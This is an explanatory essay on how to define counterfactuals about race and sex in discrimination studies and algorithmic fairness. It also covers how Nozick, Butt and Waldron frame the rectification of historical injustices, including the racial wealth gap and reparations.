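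In the best-known example, published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictional résumés to which they had randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, report that white-sounding names drew 50 per cent more callbacks for interviews, and that a stronger résumé helped applicants with white-sounding names more. Most people accept this as evidence of racial discrimination, although the researchers changed nobody's race. Scholars disagree about what the researchers did change and how it relates to race.

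### Changing what the employer perceives

Donald Rubin, who had helped to coin the slogan "no causation without manipulation", later offered a way to study race without giving up that principle. *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics* (Greiner and Rubin, 2011) shifts attention from people's actual traits to how others perceive them. In the résumé study, the treatment is then the employer's belief that an applicant is Black or white. This treatment begins when the employer first perceives the applicant's race, so researchers can hold earlier factors fixed, such as the applicant's schooling, without removing part of the effect.

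Changing only perceived race leaves out history. Weinberger (2023) points out in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* that an employer's perception today cannot explain why an applicant has their present qualifications. In the loan example, a loan officer's belief about the applicant's group may affect the decision, but it did not produce the savings of 35. The effect of perceived race therefore excludes the gap of 20 between the groups, which a corrected world is supposed to address.

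Mistaken perceptions of race also pose a problem. Suppose an employer rejects a white applicant because he wrongly believes the applicant is Black. Perceived race caused the rejection, so on Greiner and Rubin's account this looks like any other case of racial discrimination. Weinberger describes a view on which it would not be racial discrimination, because the law and social science are mainly concerned with people whose race others perceive correctly, but accepts that this view is controversial.

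### Changing one element of race

Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, such as skin colour, dialect, religion and neighbourhood. Nobody can change all of these elements, but researchers can study some of them. They can expose a decision maker to a racial cue, such as a name, or compare members of the same racial group who differ in one element. For example, they could compare how lenders treat Black applicants from different neighbourhoods.

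This fits the earlier version of the loan example, in which the groups differed by 20. A segregated neighbourhood accounted for 12 of that difference and lower pay for the other 8. A researcher can report both figures without deciding which is the effect of race.

But someone who wants to know about race still needs to know which sticks belong to the bundle and how they combine. Weinberger objects that the proposal leaves this open, and so can't explain how Bertrand and Mullainathan chose their names. They used birth certificates to find names more common among Black Americans, then surveyed people to see which race they associated with each name. Maurice and Jerome were disproportionately Black names, but they rejected both because respondents did not perceive them as Black. If a name mattered only as a part of race, Jerome would have worked as well as Jamal. Jerome was unsuitable because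 employers would not have inferred the applicant's race from it.

Kohler-Hausmann worries that if race is a bundle of elements, changing one element could change the whole bundle. If researchers flooded a city with résumés from applicants called Jamal, employers might change their idea of who has that name. Researchers can probably ignore this effect in a small experiment, but it is harder to ignore when a policy changes the schools or neighbourhoods of a whole group.

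### Changing a signal

Weinberger proposes that the résumé study changes a *signal* of race, the applicant's name, and measures the effect on callbacks. An ordinary intervention would cut the name off from its causes, and an employer could learn nothing about race from a name that had no connection with it. The researcher instead changes the name to one that the applicant would probably have had if their race had been different. A Black applicant remains Black but has a name that a white applicant might have had.

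Weinberger compares this to testing whether authenticity raises the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a researcher could label an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The value of authenticity depends on social convention, but being authentic is different from having the right label. Race can likewise be socially constructed without being the same thing as the names and other cues people use to recognise it.

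Researchers can also block a signal. One study of traffic stops compared the racial mix of drivers police stopped by day and by night, on the assumption that officers could not see a driver's race in the dark. A larger disparity by day would suggest that officers were responding to race, and the comparison does not require imagining any driver as a member of another group.

This works less well when many signals operate together. After the first US presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a woman as Donald Trump and a man as Hillary Clinton, using the same words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male "Clinton" less than the original, and some wondered why he smiled so much. But people may interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's, so the result doesn't rule out sexism in reactions to the original debate. The actor could have smiled less, but then his other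 gestures might have needed changing too. Weinberger accepts that the claim that sex or race caused the response has no clear meaning when the list of signals is open-ended.

The tests that gave ChatGPT different users' names resemble the résumé study, since the researchers changed one signal and could repeat the experiment thousands of times. A loan file is harder to change this way because an applicant's address, income and schooling may all signal race and may also help predict repayment. Weinberger says the proposal offers no new way to separate race from class, so a researcher has to draw that distinction before choosing what to change.

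### How a name changes the rest of a résumé

An employer may infer more than an applicant's race from even a single name. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving someone's race affects how people understand everything else about that person. They cite experiments in which Black-sounding names led people to form beliefs about social class and criminal records. In another study, people were more likely to see a push as violent when a Black person did the pushing.

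Their main example is a prosecutor with two files, one for a Black person and one for a white person, neither of whom has been arrested before. If the prosecutor believes that Black people are more likely to be arrested, the clean record is more surprising in the Black person's file. Similarly, if police arrested both people in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may find the location unremarkable for the Black person and odd for the white one. Giving both files the same record or location therefore makes them differ in how unusual that fact seems to the prosecutor. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare this to reading the word "effect", whose meaning does not come from adding the meaning of "e" to that of "ffect".

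Mossé and colleagues, drawing on work by Hu, describe how the same thing can happen with a résumé. Once a name has led an employer to think of an applicant as Black, the applicant's university, home town and work experience may look different too. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" doesn't alter the line about a degree, but it may change what the employer thinks the degree shows.

This does not undermine the figure of 50 per cent, because Bertrand and Mullainathan assigned the names at random, so the difference in callbacks includes every way a name affected how employers read a résumé. But such figures are hard to interpret, especially when a study finds no difference. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss research that found similar rates of prosecution for Black and white people with the same charges and number of earlier arrests. The researchers took this as evidence that perceived race had little effect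 on prosecutors in that jurisdiction. However, equal rates show fair treatment only if prosecutors ought to treat equal arrest records alike. If police arrest Black people more readily, the same number of arrests may be evidence of less crime for a Black person than for a white person, and a fair prosecutor might charge Black people less often.

The design of the résumé study also reflects a moral view. In Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020), Hu observes that the researchers gave Greg and Jamal the same qualifications but did not bother to match their favourite colours or pets. They assumed that qualifications, unlike favourite colours, could justify a difference in treatment. Few people would disagree with that assumption, but it does not come from statistics.

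### Two levels of description

The modularity objection was that a causal model cannot include both race and features that are part of what race is. Mossé and colleagues accept this and put race and those features in two separate models. They use *causal abstraction*, in which a simpler, higher-level model summarises a more detailed one.

They illustrate it with a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. The detailed model contains shades, such as crimson, scarlet, cyan and turquoise, while the simpler one contains only red and blue. An *alignment* is a function that matches values in the detailed model to values in the simpler one. Here, the alignment τ is

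τ(crimson) = τ(scarlet) = red
τ(cyan) = τ(turquoise) = blue

An alignment alone guarantees very little, because it could group any shades together. The simpler model is a proper abstraction only if the alignment is *causally consistent*, meaning that a change has the same result at both levels.

1. Change crimson to cyan in the detailed model. The bird stops pecking.
2. Use the alignment to translate this into the simpler model. Red has become blue, and the bird has stopped pecking.
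3. Start again in the simpler model and change red to blue directly. The bird stops pecking, so the results agree.

If the bird pecked at turquoise but not at cyan, the test would fail, because the effect of changing an object to "blue" would depend on the shade.

Changing an object from red to blue also changes its shade. This would violate modularity if colour and shade were variables in a single model, but it causes no problem when they are in separate models, because they are two descriptions of the same thing. Mossé and colleagues treat race in the same way. The detailed model might include a person's ancestry, appearance, name, education and neighbourhood, and the alignment between the two models specifies which combinations make someone Black or white in a particular society. Changing a person's race means changing enough of these features that the alignment assigns them a different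 race.

A résumé is another simplified description of a person, which leaves out everything that is not on the page. The study measures the effect of race if

P(callback | do(Race₁)) − P(callback | do(Race₂)) = P(callback | do(Résumé₁)) − P(callback | do(Résumé₂))

where "do" marks an intervention. This holds if both alignments are causally consistent. People who think that race is only a matter of ancestry and appearance can use the framework too, with a shorter list of features. They and their opponents can then see exactly where they disagree.

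The framework also lets a researcher decide whether a trait is part of gender separately from whether to hold it fixed. Suppose a man and a woman with matching qualifications both wear skirts to job interviews. In a single model, a researcher who holds clothing fixed has to treat it as separate from gender, which is strange when the test is about people's different expectations of how men and women dress. With two levels, the researcher can count clothing as part of gender and still hold it fixed, to find out how employers treat men who do not conform.

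### From Greg to Jamal, or from Harvard to Howard

The bird responds the same way to every shade of red, but employers may respond differently to different features associated with race. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé changes the race an employer would probably infer. Replacing "Harvard" with "Howard", a historically Black university, might do the same. Mossé and colleagues note that the two changes could easily have different effects on callbacks.

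Suppose Greg from Harvard has a 12 per cent chance of a callback, Jamal from Harvard has an 8 per cent chance, and Greg from Howard has an 11 per cent chance. The effect of race is then 4 percentage points if the name is changed, or 1 point if the university is changed. A researcher could relax the requirement of consistency and average the two. With equal weights the effect is 2.5 points, and with three-quarters of the weight on the name it is 3.25. Mossé and colleagues say that how such effects are combined should depend partly on what makes discrimination wrong. Someone who thinks it is acceptable for employers to prefer one university to another would give the change of university little weight, while someone who thinks the preference itself reflects racism would give it more.

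Researchers must also decide which people to compare. There may be many people called Greg with a given résumé and very few called Jamal, because of differences in schooling and wealth. An unusual comparison can still be fair. A researcher may believe that Black students from mostly white schools should have the same opportunities as their white classmates. If employers treat the Black students worse, that is evidence of discrimination. But if employers treat both groups alike, they might still discriminate against Black applicants from other schools. To rule out discrimination, the researcher would have to check every comparison that matters morally.

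### What to hold fixed in *Bostock*

In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered whether an employer who fires a man for being gay discriminates because of sex. As Mossé and colleagues explain, the majority asked whether changing a single fact would have changed the result. A woman attracted to men would have kept the job, so the majority found sex discrimination. The dissenting justices replied that a woman attracted to women would have lost it too.

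Both sides changed the employee's sex. The majority kept his attraction to men, which made his counterpart a heterosexual woman, while the dissenters kept him gay, which made his counterpart a woman attracted to women. Nobody can change his sex and keep both his attraction to men and his being gay.

A test for counterfactual fairness would face the same choice. Suppose a hiring model rejects anyone with a same-sex spouse, including a man with a husband. If the tester changes only the applicant's sex, the record describes a woman with a husband, and the model accepts her, so it fails the test. If the tester also changes the spouse's sex, to keep the couple a same-sex one, the model rejects the applicant again and passes.

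Mossé and colleagues show how to represent the disagreement. A model could give gender two values, man and woman, or four, by separating men and women who conform to expectations from those who don't. With four values, changing someone's sexual orientation also changes their gender. Mossé and colleagues suggest that causal consistency could help to choose between the two models. For example, if employers treat gay men very differently from other men, a model that groups all men together will predict their treatment badly.

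That is some evidence for the four values, but it can't settle the dispute. If employers paid left-handed men much less than other men, the two-valued model would also predict badly, but nobody would conclude that being left-handed was part of gender. Weinberger thinks the choice depends on whether sexual orientation belongs to the social category of sex, and on why sex deserves legal protection.

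### If race itself were different

So far, the imagined change has affected one person but not the meaning of race. Mossé and colleagues distinguish this from a change in the category itself. In their example, Oona is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones* because she is a child. We can ask whether she could have watched it if she had been an adult, or if she had been the same age but childhood did not involve supervision of what children watch.

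The same distinction gives two accounts of discrimination, which Mossé and colleagues call *attribute discrimination* and *norm discrimination*. On the first, a person is discriminated against only if she would have avoided worse treatment had her own race been different. On the second, she is discriminated against only if she would have avoided worse treatment had race itself been constituted differently. A modeller represents this second kind of change by replacing the actual alignment with another and working out what would follow.

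Norm discrimination is the closer of the two to a history change, because society differs. It also helps with the problem that a world without an injustice might have no group for a variable such as G to describe. Suppose that living in certain neighbourhoods is part of what it means to belong to group 1 today. A modeller could imagine a society where people still recognised the groups by ancestry, but membership had nothing to do with where anyone lived or worked. The modeller would then know whose savings to count as group 1's.

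However, someone has to supply this alternative version of race, and Mossé and colleagues do not derive it from any past event. If a legislature had not passed a particular unjust law, race might have come to mean less, or it might have acquired another, equally harmful meaning. A modeller who chooses the ancestry-only version is describing a preferred society and would need historical evidence to show that it would have come about.

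Redefining the groups also doesn't determine what their members would have. In the loan example, group 1 might have averaged either 45 or 50 without the unjust law, even if the groups are based on ancestry alone.

### Keeping the person's group fixed

Another way to avoid the problem is to leave everyone's race or sex as it is. Bynum and colleagues do this with *backtracking counterfactuals*. They imagine a different outcome, such as an approved loan, and ask what different starting conditions would explain it for the same person. The calculation keeps all the equations and changes only the background factors, so it doesn't need modularity.

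Suppose a bank approves anyone with savings of at least 45, and savings are 50 − 20G + U, as before. The applicant from group 1 has 35, so U is 5. To reach 45 without changing groups, the applicant would need U = 15. A member of group 0 would need only U = −5. People in group 1 therefore have to save at least 15 more than their group's average, while people in group 0 can save up to 5 less than theirs.

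In realistic cases, many different starting conditions could explain an outcome, so the modeller specifies how much weight each should have, given the person's actual conditions. Bynum and colleagues then define fairness by comparing the opportunities that remain. In their hiring example, an employer accepts everyone from the majority group, but accepts people from the minority only if their qualifications exceed a threshold. If qualifications follow the same bell curve in both groups and the threshold is the average, successful minority applicants are on average 0.8 standard deviations more qualified than successful majority applicants. The employer therefore fails a test that requires successful applicants from both groups to have the same range of opportunities.

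This replaces one set of choices with another, because the modeller has to decide which circumstances people can change and which features count as opportunities. Bynum and colleagues note that a measure of qualifications may also reflect unequal access to resources. In the loan example, U might include an inheritance, which the applicant could not change. The equations also stay the same, so the gap of 20 remains. The method can describe how much harder it is for people in group 1 to get a loan today, but not what they would have saved in a society without the injustice.

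### Finding different people to compare

*Counterfactual Situation Testing* keeps the usual intervention on race or sex but drops the requirement that everything else stay equal. The paper builds on situation testing, a legal method that compares a person who complains of discrimination with similar people inside and outside their group.

In the paper's example, a bank rejects a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Ordinary situation testing would compare women and men with roughly those figures. The new method first uses a causal model to estimate that, as a man, she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. It then compares real women whose finances resemble hers with real men whose finances resemble those estimates. If the bank rejected 12 of 15 such women and 3 of 15 such men, the rejection rates would differ by 60 percentage points.

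Using groups of real applicants makes it possible to calculate a confidence interval, which a court may want to see. In experiments, the method found more possible cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing. It found some even when the model was counterfactually fair, because a woman and her counterpart may receive the same decision while applicants similar to them receive different ones. The researchers also found discrimination against people who belonged to two disadvantaged groups at once, which testing each attribute separately had missed.

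But a bank that applied the same income threshold to everyone could fail this test because the men in the comparison earn more. As with Nora's mortgage, whether that is discrimination depends on whether the bank should be held responsible for unequal pay. The method assumes that it should. The method also depends on the equations that produced the salary of 50,796. The paper acknowledges that there is no ground truth for these equations, and suggests that experts and the people affected should agree on a causal model. Agreement would make the test more legitimate, but the salary might still be wrong.

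### Suspending judgement about race as a cause

In *Causal Agnosticism About Race*, Tolbert gives two reasons to doubt that researchers have good enough grounds to say whether race is a cause. This doubt is about what we can know, so it is compatible with race being a cause.

One problem is a lack of overlap between groups. To separate the effect of race from that of wealth, a researcher needs to observe people of each race at each level of wealth. In a society that keeps one group out of every privileged position, some of those people don't exist. Researchers wouldn't need to hold wealth fixed if it were only an effect of race, but Tolbert argues that wealth is also among the causes of race if social hierarchy helps to create racial groups.

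The other reason is that race may combine things with different effects. Doctors once studied the effect of total cholesterol on heart disease, but total cholesterol includes one type that raises the risk and another associated with lower risk. The effect of changing the total therefore depends on which type changes. Similarly, "Black" in American income statistics covers both recent Nigerian immigrants, many of whom have degrees, and people whose ancestors were enslaved in the United States. Tolbert thinks more specific variables, such as ancestry, immigration history and wealth, may predict income more reliably.

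Mossé and colleagues are more hopeful. They consider it largely an empirical question whether racial categories group people in a way that explains how others treat them. The answer may vary with the setting. Tolbert's worry about overlap does not undermine the résumé study, because the researchers could put any name on any résumé. It matters much more for estimates of savings or crime, which rely on records of people's actual lives. Those records will be least informative where segregation has been most complete, which is also where the case for correcting them may be strongest. Tolbert infers that reducing inequality between groups would make the effects of race easier to study.

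A modeller can therefore give "had this person been of another race" a precise meaning by stating which features make up race, which of them change, and what stays fixed. Other people can then check the calculation. Two modellers could both be right about the effects of neighbourhood and pay and still report different savings for the loan applicant, with one reporting 55 and the other, who holds the neighbourhood fixed, reporting 43. To choose between these figures, the bank would have to decide whether its standard of fairness should correct for residential segregation.

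## Which injustices would have to be undone, and from what date?

A bank that decided to correct for residential segregation would have to compare today's savings with those in a history without it, and it would have to choose among many such histories. Philosophers who write about reparations face the same choice. Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) gives a rule for making the comparison, as part of a theory about who is entitled to what.

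### Nozick's entitlement theory

Nozick starts with two principles. A principle of *acquisition* covers how people may come to own unowned things, and a principle of *transfer* covers how ownership may pass to others, for example by sale, gift or inheritance. People are entitled to what they have if it reached them through steps that these principles allow. When someone violates either principle, for instance by theft, fraud or enslavement, a principle of *rectification* applies.

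On this view, whether a distribution is just depends on how it came about. Nozick's best-known example starts from any distribution the reader considers just. Over a season, a million people each pay 25 cents extra to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000, more than anyone else has. Everyone gave the money freely, so Nozick concludes that the new distribution is also just, and that justice can't consist in keeping to a pattern such as equality.

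If a person's title to property comes from its history, an old theft can undermine people's title to what they own now. Other theories give the past less weight. In *Historical Justice in Post-colonial Contexts*, the philosopher Daniel Butt notes that someone who wanted to give each generation equal shares and ban inheritance would have little reason to redistribute property to correct old wrongs.

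### The rule for putting injustice right

Nozick's principle of rectification works roughly as follows:

1. Collect information about past situations, the injustices people committed in them, and what actually followed, up to the present.
2. Estimate what would have occurred without the injustice. If this is uncertain, use a probability distribution over what might have occurred, and take the expected value.
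3. Derive from this one or more descriptions of who would own what today.
4. If actual holdings match one of these descriptions, leave them alone. If they don't, bring one of the descriptions about.

Nozick sketches his principle for correcting past injustice in a few sentences and leaves open how far back the correction should go. In a footnote, he adds that if the principle yields several descriptions of who should own what, someone has to choose between them, and that the ideas about equality he otherwise argues against might play a part in that choice.

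To apply the rule, a modeller would need a list of injustices, a start date, an account of how people's holdings would have changed since then, and a way to choose among the possible results.

### Choosing the injustice and the date

Which injustices would have to be undone depends on the theory of justice. Nozick would count a law that seized property or forced people to work as an injustice. But he also thinks owners may deal with whomever they choose, so an employer who refused to hire Black workers would not seem to violate anyone's entitlements. Hellman's Darnell, whose salary was low because employers discriminated against him, might then have no claim to rectification. Many people who want fairer lending would count discrimination by employers as an injustice, so they would have a different corrected world in mind.

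One historical wrong can also contain several injustices. Pomona College's *Who Owes What?* (2019), a set of political philosophy course notes, distinguishes two in American slavery. Traders captured people and carried them across the Atlantic, and slaveholders made them work without pay. A modeller could try to undo the unpaid labour by estimating the missing wages and what families would have done with them. If the modeller also undid the capture, those families would never have left Africa, and making the actual world resemble the modelled one would mean deporting people.

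A student in the course suggested using the test only when the victims would choose it. This avoids the deportations and fits the purpose of repair, which is to help the people who suffered the wrong. But the victims' wishes then determine which parts of history to undo, so the standard is no longer simply what would have happened.

The start date matters because the victims of one injustice can be the beneficiaries of an earlier one. Suppose one people seized a valley from another in 1700, and settlers seized it from the conquerors in 1850. If the imagined history removes injustices from 1800 onward, the conquerors keep the valley, but if it removes them from 1690 onward, the original inhabitants keep it.

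Writers on slavery choose very different dates. Pomona College's *Who Owes What?* (2021), a later version of the course notes, starts with a just world before the Atlantic slave trade and imagines how it would have developed up to the present. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Resurrecting the Promise of 40 Acres* presents a plan that bases the claim for reparations on a later event, the US government's failure to give newly freed people the 40-acre plots it had promised. The plan's proponents speculate that nobody would need to consider reparations today if freed people had received the land and the government had protected their ownership.

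However, *Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1979 economic model by DeCanio, which suggests that land grants would have greatly improved the position of Black families but, at best, would eventually have brought them half of average white wealth. A history that changes only the land grants still includes slavery and the head start it gave other Americans.

The modeller then has to estimate what would have happened between the start date and the present. Nozick's principles determine which transfers are permissible but not which ones people would have made, and his critic Jeremy Waldron doubts that anyone can estimate those choices. The assumed growth rate alone makes a large difference. A dollar in 1870 would have become about $20 by 2020 if it grew by 2 per cent a year after inflation, or about $359 at 4 per cent. Real families also spend their money,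 divide it among their children and make bad investments.

### Averaging over different histories

Nozick's suggestion for uncertain cases, the expected value, is the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. It can give a result that none of the possible histories contains. Suppose a government unjustly seized a family's land in 1900. Without the seizure, there is a one-half chance that the family would still own the land, now worth 100, and a one-half chance that they would have lost it in a failed business and have nothing. The expected value is

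0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

but the family would have had either 100 or nothing.

This may still be reasonable compensation. If the government paid 50 to each of 1,000 such families whose fortunes were independent, the total would be about right. But it misdescribes the corrected world for every family, because around 500 of them would have had 100 and the rest nothing. A developer who entered 50 for everyone would therefore remove inequality that had nothing to do with the injustice. A bank that required at least 60 would refuse all 1,000 families, although about half would have qualified, and a bank that required 40 would accept them all.

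Using the most likely outcome instead would give a family 100 if their chance of keeping the land was 51 per cent, and nothing if it was 49. A developer could draw an outcome at random for each family, which would reproduce the right amount of inequality across the dataset. That might be acceptable for training data, but it would be hard to defend for settling claims, because one family could receive 100 and another with an identical history could receive nothing.

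### No contact or fair contact

Butt argues that what would probably have happened without the injustice is sometimes the wrong comparison, even if we could work it out accurately.

Historians disagree about whether former colonies are worse off than they would have been if nobody had colonised them. Niall Ferguson has defended the British Empire partly by asking whether there could, in practice, have been a less bloody path to modernity. Butt also cites a study by Feyrer and Sacerdote, which found that islands with more years of European colonial rule tend to have higher incomes today. If claims for compensation depended on a net loss compared with a world without colonialism, evidence like this could defeat them.

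Butt thinks the claims should instead depend on a comparison with a world in which the same peoples worked and traded together without domination or exploitation, however unlikely that world was. The island study can't show how much people lost by this standard, because it compares longer periods of colonial rule with shorter ones, not colonial rule with fair trade.

To defend this choice, Butt considers several ways to measure compensation. One is to restore the situation before the wrong, but the victim might have become better off since then. A more common standard is the outcome that would most probably have followed without the wrong, but this also fails in some cases. In an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, a mugger points out that a more brutal mugger would otherwise have attacked the same victim. The first mugger still owes compensation, so the right comparison is with a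 world with neither mugging. Feinberg calls this comparison "doubly counterfactual" because it changes what both muggers do.

Butt applies similar reasoning to exploitation, using the example of workers who grow coffee for a foreign company. Suppose a worker would earn 2 a day without the company, the company pays 3, and a fair wage would be 5. The worker is then 1 a day better off than with no contact, but 2 a day worse off than with fair contact.

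The mugger example only partly supports this, because it removes a second wrong, whereas fair contact adds a benefit that the company might have been free not to offer. Butt includes the benefit because the work actually took place, and a world without contact leaves out everything that work produced. This reasoning is persuasive for colonial mines and plantations, but it is less clear how it would apply when settlers drove people off their land without employing them or trading with them.

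Fair contact is also harder to specify than no contact. Butt accepts that there are many possible worlds without domination, and that what counts as just cooperation between unequal parties probably depends on a wider theory of distributive justice. No historical record could show that the fair wage was 5 rather than 4. A modeller using Butt's comparison would have to decide what was fair before calculating what colonised people would have had.

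### Undoing a loss or a transfer

In the savings example, the corrected figure depended on whether the unjust law only held group 1 back or also enriched group 0. This can decide whether the group 1 applicant with savings of 35 gets a loan. Suppose the two groups are the same size, savings average 50 in group 0 and 30 in group 1, and the averages would have been equal without the law.

If group 0 gained nothing, the applicant would have had 55, as before. If the law instead took 10 from each person in group 1 and gave it to group 0, both groups would have averaged 40, and the applicant would have had 45. A bank that lends to anyone with at least 50 would approve the applicant in the first case and refuse them in the second.

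A partial transfer is also possible. Let k be the amount per head that group 1 lost, and f the fraction of it that reached group 0. Without the law, group 1 would have averaged 30 + k and group 0 would have averaged 50 − fk. Setting these equal gives

k = 20 / (1 + f)

The applicant would have had 35 + k. That reaches 50 only if k is at least 15, which requires f to be at most one-third. The bank's decision therefore depends on whether more than a third of the lost property ended up with group 0.

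Undoing the law can also change the decision about someone in group 0. A customer in that group who has 55 today would have had 55 without the law if it only destroyed property, but 45 if it transferred 10 per head to group 0. In the second case, the bank would refuse both people in the corrected world, although today it would approve the customer from group 0.

Historians might establish where the property first went, but it may have changed hands many times since. The 2021 notes from Pomona College adapt an example by the philosopher Bernard Boxill, in which Dick steals Tom's bicycle. In the adapted version, Dick sells it to Harry for $100. Without the theft, Tom would have the bicycle and Harry would have the $100. If Dick has spent the money and can't be made to pay, Tom or Harry must bear a loss, though neither did anything wrong. The notes make the same point about slavery, because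 innocent people have long since exchanged other things for the wealth that unpaid labour produced.

### Simulating the US racial wealth gap

Derenoncourt and colleagues calculated an altered history for a real case, the gap in average wealth between Black and white Americans. They first reconstructed the actual gap from censuses, tax records from six Southern states, and later household surveys. In 1860, when most Black Americans were enslaved and could not legally own property, white Americans had about 56 times as much wealth per head. The ratio fell to 23 in 1870, about 10 in 1920 and 7 in the 1950s. By 2020 it was still about 6. (For lack of data, "white" here includes everyone who is not Black.)

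They then used a simple model in which each group's average wealth changes from one year to the next as follows:

Wₜ₊₁ = (1 + q)(Wₜ + sYₜ)

Here W is wealth, Y is income and s is the share of income that people save. The rate of capital gains, q, is how fast their assets rise in value.

In the main simulation, the researchers gave Black and white Americans the same savings rate (5 per cent) and the same rate of capital gains (1 per cent) from 1870 onwards. They kept the actual starting gaps of 23 to 1 in wealth and 3.6 to 1 in income, as well as each group's actual average income growth, which was 2.3 per cent a year for Black Americans and 2 per cent for white Americans.

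Black Americans' average wealth in 1870 was roughly equal to a year's income, so let both be 1. White wealth is then 23 and white income is 3.6. In the model, Black wealth a year later is 1.01 × (1 + 0.05) = 1.06, and white wealth is 1.01 × (23 + 0.18) = 23.41. The ratio has fallen from 23 to about 22.1. Black wealth grows faster at first because savings are large compared with existing wealth. As that wealth grows, the same savings make less difference and the gap closes more slowly.

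With equal rates, the ratio reaches 3 to 1 in 2020 and is still 1.4 to 1 in 2200. The researchers also ran a version in which the income gap was already at its 2020 level in 1870. The last row of the table follows directly from the equation and is not one of their simulations.

| What is different from 1870 onwards | White-to-Black wealth ratio in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (actual history) | about 6 to 1 |
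| Equal rates of saving and capital gains | 3 to 1 |
| Equal rates, and the income gap at its 2020 level | 1.8 to 1 |
| Equal rates, equal incomes and equal starting wealth | 1 to 1 |

The ratio depends mainly on which differences the modeller removes. The main simulation does not remove slavery's effects on starting wealth and income. It also keeps the actual growth of incomes, which segregated schools and employer discrimination affected. Someone who wanted to undo those injustices could not use 3 to 1 as the corrected figure.

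The simulation may also remove more than the effects of injustice. Derenoncourt and colleagues estimate that the gap's actual path fits a Black savings rate 1.3 percentage points lower than the white rate, and a rate of capital gains 0.2 points lower. They describe many injustices that could have contributed, including violent destruction of Black-owned property and exclusion from banks and housing markets. But they could not measure each group's rates directly before the Second World War, and setting the rates equal removes the whole difference, whatever caused it.

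White wealth hardly changes between the simulation and the version that best fits actual history, so the calculation treats unequal conditions after 1870 as a loss to Black Americans rather than a transfer to white Americans. If white Americans also gained from those conditions, for example by buying land closed to Black buyers, removing those gains would bring the ratio below 3 to 1.

The main model also holds each group's savings and capital gains rates constant for 150 years and assumes that neither rate affects the other, though the researchers note that people who expect poor returns may save less. What people own matters too. Another simulation kept each group's assets as they were in 1983 and changed only later prices. The actual ratio in 2019 was 6.6, but it would have been about 8 if only share prices had risen and 5.2 if only house prices had risen. White households owned far more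 shares, so a modeller would have to estimate how many shares Black households would have bought in a different past.

Derenoncourt and colleagues wanted to explain why the racial wealth gap has lasted so long. Their model suits that purpose because it shows that a large initial gap can persist for generations even under equal conditions. A lender would need much more detail, because group averages don't determine what a particular applicant would have had without past injustice.

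### A rough substitute for history

Nozick recognises that people would often lack the information his rule requires. Near the end of his chapter on distributive justice, he suggests that they might use a patterned principle as a rough rule of thumb for rectification. A patterned principle distributes according to some general feature, such as need.

Nozick's example assumes that victims of injustice generally end up worse off than they would otherwise have been, and that the worst-off group in society is the most likely to contain victims of the most serious injustices, or their descendants. A society that lacked detailed records might then try to make its worst-off group as well off as possible. This rule resembles John Rawls's principle, which Nozick criticises for much of the chapter, but here he uses it to estimate what correcting past injustices would require. He admits that the rule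 may be implausible, and says that each society would have to find the rule that best fits its own past.

Given this concession, Nozick writes that nobody can use his theory to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless rectification clearly could not justify the scheme. He thinks it would go too far to "introduce socialism as the punishment for our sins", but he accepts that past injustices might require a more extensive state for a time.

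Some proposals for reparations already use a rule of this kind. Derenoncourt and colleagues discuss one by Darity and Mullen, who treat the present wealth gap as a summary of past harm. They propose paying $267,000 to each American descendant of enslaved people, which would close the average gap between them and white Americans. This requires no simulation of the years since 1870, but it assumes that average wealth would have been equal without the injustice. Derenoncourt and colleagues also calculate that a 9 per cent tax on white wealth could fund payments of $166,460 to every Black American and make average wealth equal. Like undoing a transfer, this would lower white wealth as well as raise Black wealth.

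A bank could use demographic parity in the same way, approving the same share of each group without establishing whether the applicant would have had 45 or 55. But parity between groups does not determine which members of group 1 should get the loans, and some of their families may have lost far more than others. The bank would also need some evidence about what would have happened without the injustice to know whether equal approval rates were a good approximation.

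## Is there a fact about what would have happened, and to whom?

Nozick's principle of rectification depends on an estimate of what would have happened without an injustice. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron challenged that estimate in the first part of his 1992 article "Superseding Historic Injustice", before turning to his thesis about changed circumstances.

If the family whose land the government seized in 1900 had kept it, what happened to the land afterwards would have depended on what they and their heirs chose to do. An owner might have left it to his children, sold it for a fair price or gambled it away. Nobody in the family made that choice, because the government already had the land. *Uncertain Justice*, a paper about reparations for American slavery, quotes Waldron's view that "there is no fact of the matter" about such questions.

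Three separate claims are easy to run together here:

- Nobody can know what the family would have done.
- There is nothing to know, because a free choice that nobody made has no result.
- Knowing would not settle what anyone owes, because a predicted choice lacks the authority of a real one.

Better evidence could help with ignorance, but it could not supply a missing fact or give a prediction moral weight.

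### Can anyone estimate what people would have chosen?

Small differences in an estimate compound over generations. Suppose each generation of the family had a 90 per cent chance of preserving the land's value, and would otherwise have lost all of it. The chance that the value survives five generations is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. With an 80 per cent chance each time, it is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If the land would be worth 100 today, the expected value drops from 59 to 33. No historian could tell from the records whether 90 or 80 per cent was right.

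*Uncertain Justice* replies that ordinary claims for damages involve the same kind of guesswork. Suppose someone smashes a woman's car window when she is about to drive to the airport, so she has to take an expensive taxi. If the window had stayed intact, lightning might have struck the car, or she might have decided not to fly. An assessor ignores those possibilities and awards her the fare, perhaps minus what she would have spent on petrol and parking.

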